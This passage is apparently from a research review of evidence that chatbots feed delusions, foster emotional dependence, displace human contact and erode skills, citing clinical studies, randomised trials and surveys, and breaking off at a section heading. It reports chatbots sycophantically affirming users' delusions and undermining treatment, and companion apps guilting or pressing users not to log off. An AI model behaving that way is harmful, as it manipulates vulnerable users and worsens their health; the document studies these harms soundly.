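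*AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald et al., 2026) reports interviews with nine people who say they went through a spiral. Many of the people the Stanford researchers interviewed had also contributed chat logs, and their accounts matched the logs. This makes their stories more credible, but the three studies are closer to one body of evidence than to three independent ones.

### What clinicians have recorded

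Clinical records include patients who would never join a support group. In Denmark, Olsen and colleagues searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and found 38 patients whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them. Aarhus University's *New research* stresses that the study doesn't establish a direct causal link. Only 11 of the 38 cases mainly concerned delusions. The others included suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and the criteria were broad enough to include asking a chatbot about suicide methods. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

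Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, had warned in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions. He believes the 38 patients are a small fraction of those affected, and the notes probably do miss cases. But he also acknowledges that such notes have become more common partly because clinicians are more aware of chatbots, so the increase is weak evidence that the problem is growing.

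Chatbot use had apparently affected the delusions of about one in 4,900 of the Danish patients, a rate similar to the one in 7,700 among the American patients in Bergson and colleagues' study. Bergson and colleagues also sorted their 28 cases by the chatbot's apparent role. It seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three.

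Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use was harmless. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That is plausible, but clinicians may also ask new patients more about what happened before they fell ill. A first episode of psychosis also need not be a first psychiatric illness, and 25 of the 28 had previously taken psychiatric medication. Most of the cases (24) appeared after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but most of the growth in chatbot use also came after that release.

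Case reports show how chatbot use can combine with other causes of false beliefs. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who understood how language models work. She had depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant for ADHD, and had just been on call for 36 hours with little sleep. She asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot at first warned her that it could never replace him. As she pressed it through a second sleepless night, it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was "at the edge of something". Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with her brother.

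She recovered on antipsychotic medication, but her outpatient psychiatrist stopped it and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she again believed she was in contact with her brother. By then ChatGPT had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and the new delusions arose largely without its encouragement.

Pierre and colleagues think ChatGPT helped form the first delusions, but they also think the relapse supports the view that its role was coincidental. The relapse is good evidence that Ms. A could become psychotic without a chatbot's agreement. It is weaker evidence about the first episode, because a person who has been psychotic once may relapse more easily. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

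Two reports suggest that chatbots can also do harm after an illness has begun. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. His psychosis came before the chatbot use, and after six weeks of treatment with little improvement, he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Even if drugs or an earlier psychosis caused these illnesses, a chatbot could still have prolonged one by turning the patient against treatment.

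### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to argue against the theory using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. GPT-4 Turbo is long obsolete, but the finding has held up. In a 2025 replication by Esther Boissin and colleagues, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking with a human expert.

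These experiments show that talking with a chatbot about a false belief doesn't always strengthen it. They are less informative about spirals, because the chatbot had instructions to disagree, while Brooks's chatbot was free to go along with him. The conversations were also short, and most people who believe a conspiracy theory aren't deluded. A clinical delusion is by definition a belief that resists contrary evidence, and therapists often find that contradicting one does little good.

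In early 2026, Costello and colleagues reported experiments in which GPT-4o argued either for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Arguing for a theory raised belief in it about as much as arguing against it lowered belief. Instructing the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief. Much therefore depends on which side a chatbot takes by default.

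Newer models seem to reinforce false beliefs less often. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which GPT-4o did especially badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises. This agrees with Ms. A's experience and with the earlier audit, which found ChatGPT-5 less likely than ChatGPT-4o to reinforce delusions. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in the GPT-5 logs, but they had too little data to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o.

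Most of the detailed evidence about real spirals comes from GPT-4o, which is several generations old. If spirals depend on a chatbot's agreement, they should be rarer among users of the models on sale at the end of 2026. If they are just as common per user, sycophancy will look like a much weaker explanation.

### What would refute the claim

The claim that chatbots cause new psychotic illness would be hard to defend if heavy users had no more new cases than similar light users, after allowing for prior illness. Suppose a study followed 100,000 people in each group for a year and found 54 new cases among the heavy users and 27 among the light users. If 30 of the 54 had sought help for early symptoms before their chatbot use became heavy, and 3 of the 27 had done so by the time the study began, each group would have 24 cases without earlier symptoms, and the apparent doubling of risk would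 disappear.

That result would show that chatbots don't make healthy people psychotic, but they could still make early symptoms worse, as they seemed to do in most of the American cases. To test for that, researchers would have to start with people who already have early symptoms and compare how many heavy and light users develop full psychosis. They should also record how many in each group stop taking their medication. If heavy use made no difference to either outcome, and the groups had been equally ill at the start, there would be little support left for the claim that chatbots amplify psychosis.

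Neither comparison would include someone like Brooks, who might never see a psychiatrist. To study spirals outside the clinic, researchers could recruit regular chatbot users who hold an unusual theory and randomly assign half to a chatbot that checks claims and raises objections, and half to an ordinary one. Every month for a year, they would ask the users how sure they are of the theory and record what the users do about it, such as spending savings or leaving a job. If confidence and such decisions developed similarly in both groups, the chatbot's agreement would not be what drives the spiral.

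## Emotional dependence and less human contact

Attachment to a chatbot can do harm even if the chatbot never confirms a false belief. Concerns about attachment are usually about emotional dependence and displacement. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for comfort or company so heavily that being without it causes distress or impairment. Displacement means that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. News stories often describe both in the same person, but each can occur alone.

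Emotional dependence on a chatbot and reduced human contact can occur separately. A student who spends Friday evenings with a companion app instead of his friends has less human contact, but he isn't dependent on the app if he cheerfully goes out when it breaks down. A nurse who can't sleep until she has talked through her shift with ChatGPT may be dependent on it, yet see her family as much as ever. Loneliness doesn't always accompany dependence either. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites research on companion users that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but scored higher on problematic use.

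### Enjoyment, frequent use and grief

Frequent use is often treated as a sign of dependence, perhaps because it is easy to count. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, in which 15% logged on every day and 42% a few times a week. More than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. An ordinary habit such as reading the newspaper could produce similar figures. Someone who opens the app twice a month, but only when they are desperate and know no other way to calm down, may be more dependent than many daily users.

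Enjoyment is a poor guide to dependence too, because people can want something more while liking it less, as smokers often do. Users' statements in transcripts can be just as hard to interpret. In the conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, emotional dependence was the third most common behaviour to appear alongside relational harm, with 25 instances. One user felt sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". This user may well have been dependent, but the sadness was about having nobody else, which the chatbot may not have caused.

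Grief at losing a chatbot shows attachment, which is necessary for emotional dependence but doesn't prove it. Such grief was most widespread after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), users called the newer models "cold" and "soulless", and protested so strongly that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. In early 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model that February. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes a user in "full grief mode" who had named the chatbot Hugh and wished for a chance to say goodbye.

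*The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) examined posts from the first 48 hours after the switch away from GPT-4o and found language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones. These are shares of posts rather than users, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. The gap between the languages may reflect differences in how people complain online as much as differences in how attached they were.

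People can grieve for a dog without having depended on it, so grief over losing GPT-4o doesn't show that its users were dependent. Researchers would need to know how those users were sleeping, working and coping a month later. Even users who say nothing may be struggling. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) argues that society doesn't recognise this kind of loss, so users who expect ridicule play down their distress. Companies could reduce the distress whether or not users were dependent, for example by announcing retirements well ahead and keeping the old model available alongside the new one for a while.

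### A housebound user

A person can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot even if it hasn't reduced their human contact. Suppose an 84-year-old widow can't leave her flat, has no visitors, phones nobody, and talks with a chatbot for three hours a day. The chatbot can't be displacing human company, because she has none. But if the service went down for a day and she couldn't eat or sleep, she would meet the definition of dependence.

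It is less clear that this dependence harms her on balance. Without the chatbot she would avoid one terrible day, but she would lose three hours of company every other day. Much of the danger is that she could easily lose the chatbot and has nobody to fall back on. Its provider can raise the price, change its personality or close the service. A person who depends on a daughter's phone calls is vulnerable too, but a business decision is unlikely to end those calls.

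A chatbot could also displace human contact in a less obvious way. If a user seems cheerful and her doctor therefore doesn't mention a telephone befriending scheme, or if she hears of the scheme but doesn't bother to join, she loses company she would have had without the chatbot.

Even people with friends often use chatbots when no friend is available. In interviews by the research institute Data & Society, participants repeatedly said they turned to chatbots when they were alone, often late at night or between engagements (Data & Society's *All the Lonely People*). Late-night use is more likely to displace sleep than time with friends. The psychologist Elizabeth Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food (Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*).

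### Six trials

Since 2025, several randomised trials have measured loneliness, attachment or social contact. Two of them compare more chatbot use with less. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked people to start talking with a chatbot every day. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports what happened when users stopped using chatbots.

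Another two studies gave every participant a chatbot and varied its behaviour. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) varied the voice and the topic. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the chatbot behaved as if seeking a relationship with the user.

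The last two studies compared a chatbot with a different activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared it with word games. A University of British Columbia (UBC) team led by Ruo-Ning Li compared it with texting another student (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026).

| Trial | Size and length | What the groups did | Main result |
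|---|---|---|---|
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults, 28 days | Daily personal conversations with a chatbot, or life as usual | Chatbot group lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied, with more dinners alone |
| *AI Deactivation* | 625 users, surveyed up to five times | Stopped using AI, or carried on | Those who stopped were less lonely and more sociable |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 British adults, four weeks | Chatbots ranging from cold to very warm | Warmer chatbots raised sadness at parting by 6 points out of 100, with no clear effect on social health |
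| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Text or one of two voices, with personal, impersonal or free topics | No significant effect of the assigned conditions |
| UBC | 296 first-year students, two weeks | Texted a student, texted a supportive chatbot, or kept a one-sentence journal | Only texting a student reduced loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 American adults recruited online, 21 days | Replika or word games for ten minutes a day | No significant effect on loneliness or social health |

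The results conflict less than they seem to, because Guingrich and Graziano's study would probably have missed a small harm or benefit. After dropouts, it compared 78 Replika users with 77 people who played word games. With groups of that size, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, but only about a 10% chance of detecting one of 0.1.

In Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, where every participant had a chatbot, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly, but the researchers note that holidays or the season might explain both changes.

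### The French trial

Fréget and colleagues ran the largest test of the claim that chatbots cause loneliness. In early 2026, they asked half the participants to have at least one brief conversation a day with any chatbot they liked about personal matters, such as their feelings, goals or worries, while a comparison group carried on as usual. The participants who talked to chatbots found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they were lonelier than the comparison group and spent less time in person with friends and family, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

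The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and in such a large trial even tiny effects can be statistically significant. The researchers' advance plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), calculated that the trial could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations even after an expected 20% of participants dropped out. An effect that small would move a typical person from being lonelier than 50% of the population to being lonelier than about 52%.

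The main analysis also measures the effect of asking people to chat, whether or not they did. Participants kept their own count of the days they complied. If only half had followed the instruction and the rest were unaffected, the effect on those who chatted would be twice the measured effect. A small average effect could therefore hide a more serious one among people who chatted every day.

The cause of the harm is harder to identify. A brief conversation takes minutes, so it can't have used up the time for dinner with a friend. If people ate alone more often because the chatbot displaced company, it must have made them want company less. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving someone slightly less inclined to go out or call anyone. This fits Ibrahim's paper on sycophantic AI, whose title states the finding that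 such AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying.

Alternatively, thinking about one's problems every day for a month may be bad for people, with or without a chatbot. The French trial had no group that wrote about its worries in a diary, so it can't separate the two explanations. A clue comes from Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics with a chatbot. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. Both groups used a chatbot, so the topic must have made the difference.

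Participants in the French trial also knew which group they were in. Someone who has spent a month telling a chatbot about their feelings might say on a questionnaire that they feel lonelier, even if their social life hasn't changed. This is less likely to explain the result for dinners, which people can count, but participants still had to remember and report them.

The deactivation experiment strengthens the case for harm because it changed use in the opposite direction. The 306 people who stopped using AI became less lonely and more sociable relative to the 319 who carried on. This supports the idea that chatbots displace human contact, but if anything it counts against widespread dependence, since dependent people should feel worse without a chatbot. A few participants might have felt worse without affecting the average much. Some of the extra contact may also have been practical, such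 as phoning a parent instead of asking ChatGPT how to fix a tap.

### Why a kind chatbot may not reduce loneliness

The researchers in the UBC trial instructed the students' chatbot to listen, validate feelings and express care. It showed more empathy than the human partners did. Students felt better after talking to it than after writing in their journals, but two weeks later their loneliness had not improved.

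Li's explanation is that people need to give support as well as receive it. Students expressed much less empathy towards the chatbot Sam than towards a human partner. A fellow student can also help someone make other friends, for example by inviting them to a study group. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

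The human partners had an advantage unrelated to being human, because each pair met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. Most of the students also weren't very lonely to begin with, so the chatbot had little loneliness to reduce. The researchers stress that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. It does suggest that replacing an hour with a person with an hour with a chatbot might bring the same comfort that evening but do less to reduce loneliness in the long run.

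Users' own impressions may not be a reliable guide to how a chatbot has affected their social lives. Guingrich and Graziano found that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported greater benefits to their relationships with family and friends, but their scores on a separate scale of social health were no different.

### Varying how much a chatbot seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing whether chatbots can cause dependence. They used a steering vector to control a chatbot's warmth more precisely than written instructions allow. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a direction in those numbers that corresponded to relationship-seeking. They added this direction, multiplied by a number λ, while the model was writing. At λ = −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at λ = +1 it displayed emotions,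 claimed to have had its own experiences and took a great interest in the user. They made five versions, all built on Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta.

Participants talked with their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The study distinguishes liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the urge to have it again. Most pleasures involve both, but people with an addiction may keep wanting something they no longer much enjoy.

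People kept wanting the relationship-seeking versions even as their liking for them faded. In the first conversation, people rated these versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Each week, people who had the warmer versions felt sadder when the conversations ended than people who had the cold ones, and this difference grew over the month. They also became about 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future, though their sense that the chatbot understood them declined.

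To check these answers against behaviour, the researchers gave people the option of saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, which took extra time. After a month, 44% did so. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as among 1,506 other people who had talked with a chatbot only once, though this comparison wasn't randomised. Some people were probably just being polite, but politeness doesn't easily explain why those who said goodbye reported much more sadness at parting.

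The warmer versions had no detectable effect on social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social connectedness. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.10, so any harm to people's social lives within a month was probably small. The trial is therefore evidence of growing attachment to chatbots, but not of chatbots displacing human contact.

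Sadness when a conversation ends is much less serious than distress or impairment. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, and many people feel something similar on the last day of an evening class. Kirk and colleagues also report that 23.0% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure is less worrying than it sounds, because the researchers sorted people into four profiles by whether their liking and wanting were rising or falling, and random drift in the ratings would have put about a quarter of them in each.

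The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more showed the dependency profile. When people also discussed personal matters, as companion users do, it was one more for every 11. If anything like this held for the hundreds of millions who use companion apps, it would affect many people, although nobody has shown that the profile predicts later problems.

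Attachment was highest at a moderate λ of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 had a λ of 0.28, and that models had become steadily more relationship-seeking since 2023. Companies that tune chatbots to what people like in a first conversation could therefore unintentionally end up near the level that produces the most attachment.

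### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

Some companion apps make it harder for users to end a conversation. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a GPT model play a user on six apps. After four exchanges, the model said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories. These included implying that the user was hurting the chatbot by leaving, pressing the user with questions, and carrying on as though the user hadn't said goodbye.

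*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, reports that five of six chatbot apps used tactics such as suggesting that the user would miss out on something or describing the chatbot as physically holding the user back. It also reports that these tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of ordinary people.

This is good evidence that some apps prolong conversations, but staying for a few more messages isn't dependence. People might reply out of politeness or curiosity, or to complain. A clingy chatbot could also drive users away for good, since the warmest version in Kirk's study put people off. To test whether the tactics cause dependence, researchers could randomly remove them for half of an app's users and see whether those users found it easier to stop for the night and slept longer.

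Companion chatbots aren't necessarily more habit-forming than other pastimes either. When Guingrich and Graziano contacted their participants four weeks after the trial, the word games (the *New York Times* crossword, Wordle and Connections) had proved more habit-forming than Replika, though these games are probably more habit-forming than most pastimes.

### Longer studies

A month is a short time for friendships to weaken, but studies that last a year have had to let people choose how much they use chatbots. Participants in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues also had some choice. The researchers asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and average daily use ranged from about one minute to 28. Those who used it more were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their starting levels, but they may have chatted longer because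 they were lonely or unhappy.

The first version of that paper also reported that voice chatbots reduced loneliness and dependence compared with text, after adjusting for time spent chatting. But voice led people to chat for longer, so the adjustment removed part of the effect being measured and made the groups less comparable. The revised version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

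Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. At each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice on life decisions (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

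The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, the influence seemed to run both ways. Isolated people used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

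Dunn thinks the broader measure would take longer to change because it reflects a more stable part of a person's life. That is reasonable, but if chatbots were displacing much human contact, some of the loss should have appeared within a year. Answers to the single question may also have reflected passing moods. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory, and only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

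In *Living with AI Companions*, Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

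According to the abstract, less time with other people "mainly" explained the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. The coefficients don't support this very well. For intensity of use, the part of the link explained by time with people was −0.02, and the rest was −0.06. Time with people therefore accounted for less than a third of the total, although the −0.06 wasn't statistically significant. Both effects are also small. Someone whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through less time with people.

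A bigger problem is that Yutong Zhang and colleagues measured time with people only at the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being. They can't tell whether heavy users had started seeing their friends less or had always seen little of them. The 743 people who didn't return may also have differed from those who did, for example by losing interest in chatbots.

### Evidence that chatbots relieve loneliness

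Short experiments have found benefits. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026, first circulated in 2024) found that talking with an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as talking with another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* notes that the relief lasted "at least for a short time". The chatbots tested are now old, but newer ones hold better conversations, so there is little reason to think that the immediate relief has disappeared.

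A Chinese study reports much longer-lasting benefits. College students with severe loneliness talked regularly with Replika, and after one, three and five months their loneliness had fallen more than that of students who relied on standard psychological support (Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*). They were also less socially anxious. If the two groups were similar at the start, this is a serious counterexample to the idea that companion chatbots bring only brief comfort.

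It could fit with the French and UBC trials if chatbots help the loneliest people and do little for everyone else, or harm them slightly. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large survey of Japanese adults in which AI companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey in which users with few social ties had lower well-being if they went to AI companions for emotional support. Neither survey can show that using companions caused the difference in well-being. The French trial could help settle the matter because its plan includes comparing the effect on people who were more and less lonely at the start.

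Older adults might be the best candidates for companion chatbots. In a New York pilot programme that Osmonbekov mentions, nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Because the decline was measured only among users, it doesn't show how much the chatbot contributed. But many older people live more like the widow in her flat than like first-year students, so a result from a university campus is a poor reason to take chatbots away from them.

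Therapy chatbots have been tested in more trials than companion chatbots. They lead users through structured exercises, such as those from cognitive behavioural therapy. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, rates the evidence that they reduce symptoms in the short term as stronger than the evidence for companions, though many of the trials were small and their results varied. A course of exercises is also meant to end with the person no longer needing it, so its benefits may not carry over to a companion that people keep for years.

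Chatbots can also lead to more human contact. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to have the conversation than those who used the AI for something unrelated.

### Relief tonight and harm over a month

A chatbot can relieve someone's loneliness each evening but make them lonelier overall if it leads them to see friends less often. Suppose a man's nightly chat lowers his loneliness by 10 points out of 100 for two hours, which is an average reduction of 1.25 points over his 16 waking hours. Because he feels better, he skips one weekly dinner with friends that used to lower his loneliness by 6 points for two days. Missing the dinner raises his average loneliness over the week by about 1.7 points, so he ends up about half a point lonelier overall.

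The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the timing of a survey matters. A researcher who questioned him straight after a chat would correctly find that his loneliness had dropped by 10 points, while one who questioned him at the end of the month would correctly find a slight rise. He would probably say that the chatbot helps, because he can feel the relief but not the effect of a dinner that didn't happen. The widow, who has the same chats but no dinners to lose, would be 1.25 points less lonely.

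Relief can also fade even when chatbot use doesn't displace anything. Loneliness is a gap between the company someone wants and the company they have, and a better mood doesn't close it. The mood boost may also shrink. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warmer versions improved people's mood more than the cold ones, but the benefit declined from session to session. This would explain a month with no improvement, like the one in the UBC trial. Loneliness would increase, as it did in France, only if something else got worse, such as people spending less time with friends or more time brooding.

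### What would refute each claim

To test for dependence, researchers could pay regular users of a companion app to give it up for a week chosen at random, and pay regular players of a word game to give up the game. They would record both groups' sleep, missed work and distress during that week. If the companion users coped as well as the players, that would weaken the case for dependence. If they coped worse, but people who had used the app for two years did no worse than those who had used it for two months, dependence might exist without building up over time. Researchers would have to leave out anyone at risk of a crisis, so a reassuring result wouldn't apply to the people who worry clinicians most. A long, unplanned outage would provide a rougher test that includes them.

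Testing whether chatbots displace human contact requires a trial that measures time with other people over six months or more, preferably with diaries or phone records as well as memory. Suppose people without a chatbot eat about three dinners a week alone, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Detecting one extra solitary dinner every five weeks would take about 2,450 people in each group. The displacement claim would have little support if people assigned to use a companion chatbot saw friends and family as often as the rest, and heavy users who halved their chatbot time saw them no more than before, even if the heavy users were lonely.

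Neither result would answer the question for housebound people, who need a separate trial. Researchers could give half of a group a chatbot, wait three months, and then offer everyone a weekly call from a volunteer. If the chatbot users accepted the calls as often as the others and continued them for as long, the chatbot would not be keeping them from human company.

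## Loss of skill and independent thinking

Skill loss means getting worse at something, or never learning it, because a chatbot does the work that would have been practice. A student who has a chatbot write every essay may finish a degree without learning to write one, and a programmer who has one fix every bug may get worse at debugging.

### Lost skills, unlearned skills and less checking

Performing worse without a chatbot is a sign of lost skill only if the person also performs worse than they did before using one, or worse than similar people who never used one. Suppose a translator finishes ten pages a day with a chatbot and four without it. If she finished six a day before she started using it, her skill has declined. If she always finished four, she has lost no skill, and the chatbot just makes her faster.

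Ben has used the chatbot since his first day and has never translated a page alone. He may have failed to learn a skill, which is different from losing one, so the right comparison is with beginners who trained without a chatbot.

Clara translates as well as ever, but she has stopped comparing the chatbot's drafts with the originals. She would still notice a mistake if she looked, and she could start checking again tomorrow if a client complained. After some years of not checking, though, she might lose the ability to spot mistakes.

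These effects don't depend on hallucination. Perfect drafts would give Anna and Ben as little practice as flawed ones, and would give Clara more reason to stop checking, because she would never find an error. But Clara's habit does damage only once the chatbot makes an error, since checking a chatbot that was always right would be a waste of time.

### When losing a skill is a harm

Most sailors can no longer find their position from the stars, and few people consider this a great loss, because GPS does the job better. The skill still has some value as a backup. The US Navy dropped celestial navigation from its officers' training but restored it in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could jam GPS. But a crew usually notices when GPS fails, because the screen goes blank or shows the ship on land, and one trained navigator can serve the whole ship.

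Losing the ability to judge whether an answer is right is especially dangerous, because people can then no longer tell when the chatbot is wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of a hospital's drug doses wrong, and a pharmacist who checks them catches 80% of the errors. Patients then get the wrong dose in 0.4% of cases. If the pharmacist can no longer tell a sensible dose from a dangerous one, the rate goes back up to 2% without any visible change on the screen.

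The same example shows why the skill might matter less in future. If a better chatbot got only 0.1% of doses wrong, patients would be safer with it unchecked than they were with the old chatbot and a skilled pharmacist. The hospital would still need someone who could confirm that rate, but it wouldn't need that person on every ward. Anthropic argues for keeping such skills in programming, where it expects people to need them to "catch errors, guide output, and ultimately provide oversight". That argument is convincing as long as skilled people catch errors that the chatbots miss.

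Some skills are worth having even if a chatbot can do the same work, because people need them to learn other skills or value them for their own sake. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, and someone who enjoys writing loses that enjoyment by giving it up, however good the chatbot's prose is.

### The argument

The claim that chatbots cause harmful skill loss has four premises:

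1. People hand over mental work to chatbots.
2. As a result, they practise less.
3. With less practice, they lose the ability or fail to develop it.
4. They still need the ability.

The harm is systemic only if it also builds up. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a cycle that Choudhuri and colleagues proposed after surveying 299 science and engineering students. In the proposed cycle, repeated delegation weakens a student's ability to work alone, which leads the student to delegate more. This is plausible, but one survey can't show that the cycle happens.

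The fourth premise depends on the skill, as with the sextant and the pharmacist. Experiments can test the other three.

### Do people practise less?

Some of the best evidence that chatbots reduce learning comes from *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses logs from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform that adjusts problems to each student. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, summarises what appears to be the same study, covering 3.2 million interactions over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem a chatbot could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised questions testing what they had retained.

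The supervised questions matter because students can't answer them by pasting them into ChatGPT. However, platform logs don't normally record what students do in another window, so only the timing and the kind of problem link the result to chatbots. Four of the researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS, though it is hard to see how the company would gain from this result.

A chatbot doesn't always reduce practice. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), 334 university students had 25 minutes to study for a test that rewarded good scores. Some had only a textbook, while others also had an AI tutor, either throughout or after ten minutes of reading alone. Students with a tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those without, and those with unlimited access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those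 who had to read first. The tutor did not displace reading. However, students who are rewarded for learning and face a test within minutes have little reason to avoid the work, so the result may not hold for ordinary homework.

The evidence about checking is weaker. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites a survey in which office workers reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. *PAUSE* cites another survey, of 666 people, which found weaker critical thinking among those who used AI more, especially the young. Neither survey shows that chatbots caused the difference, because people who dislike hard thinking may use chatbots more.

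### School mathematics with and without a guarded tutor

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on failure to learn, in which 839 Turkish high school students practised mathematics on a website. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), one group could use GPT-4 freely, a second could use a version instructed to withhold direct answers, and a third had no AI. All the students then took an exam without help.

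Students with AI did better than the others while practising, but in the exam, those who had used GPT-4 freely did worse than those who had never had it. The guarded tutor largely prevented this loss, but its users no longer did better than students without AI once the tutor was removed. As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) stresses, preventing the loss doesn't mean that the tutor's users learned more.

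This supports the third premise for students learning new material. It also shows that finished homework is an unreliable measure of learning, since one group with AI scored better than the students without AI in practice but worse in the exam. But GPT-4 made mistakes in mathematics, and the guarded version may have made fewer because it drew on advice from teachers. Hallucination could therefore explain part of the difference between the two AI groups.

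### Programmers learning a new library

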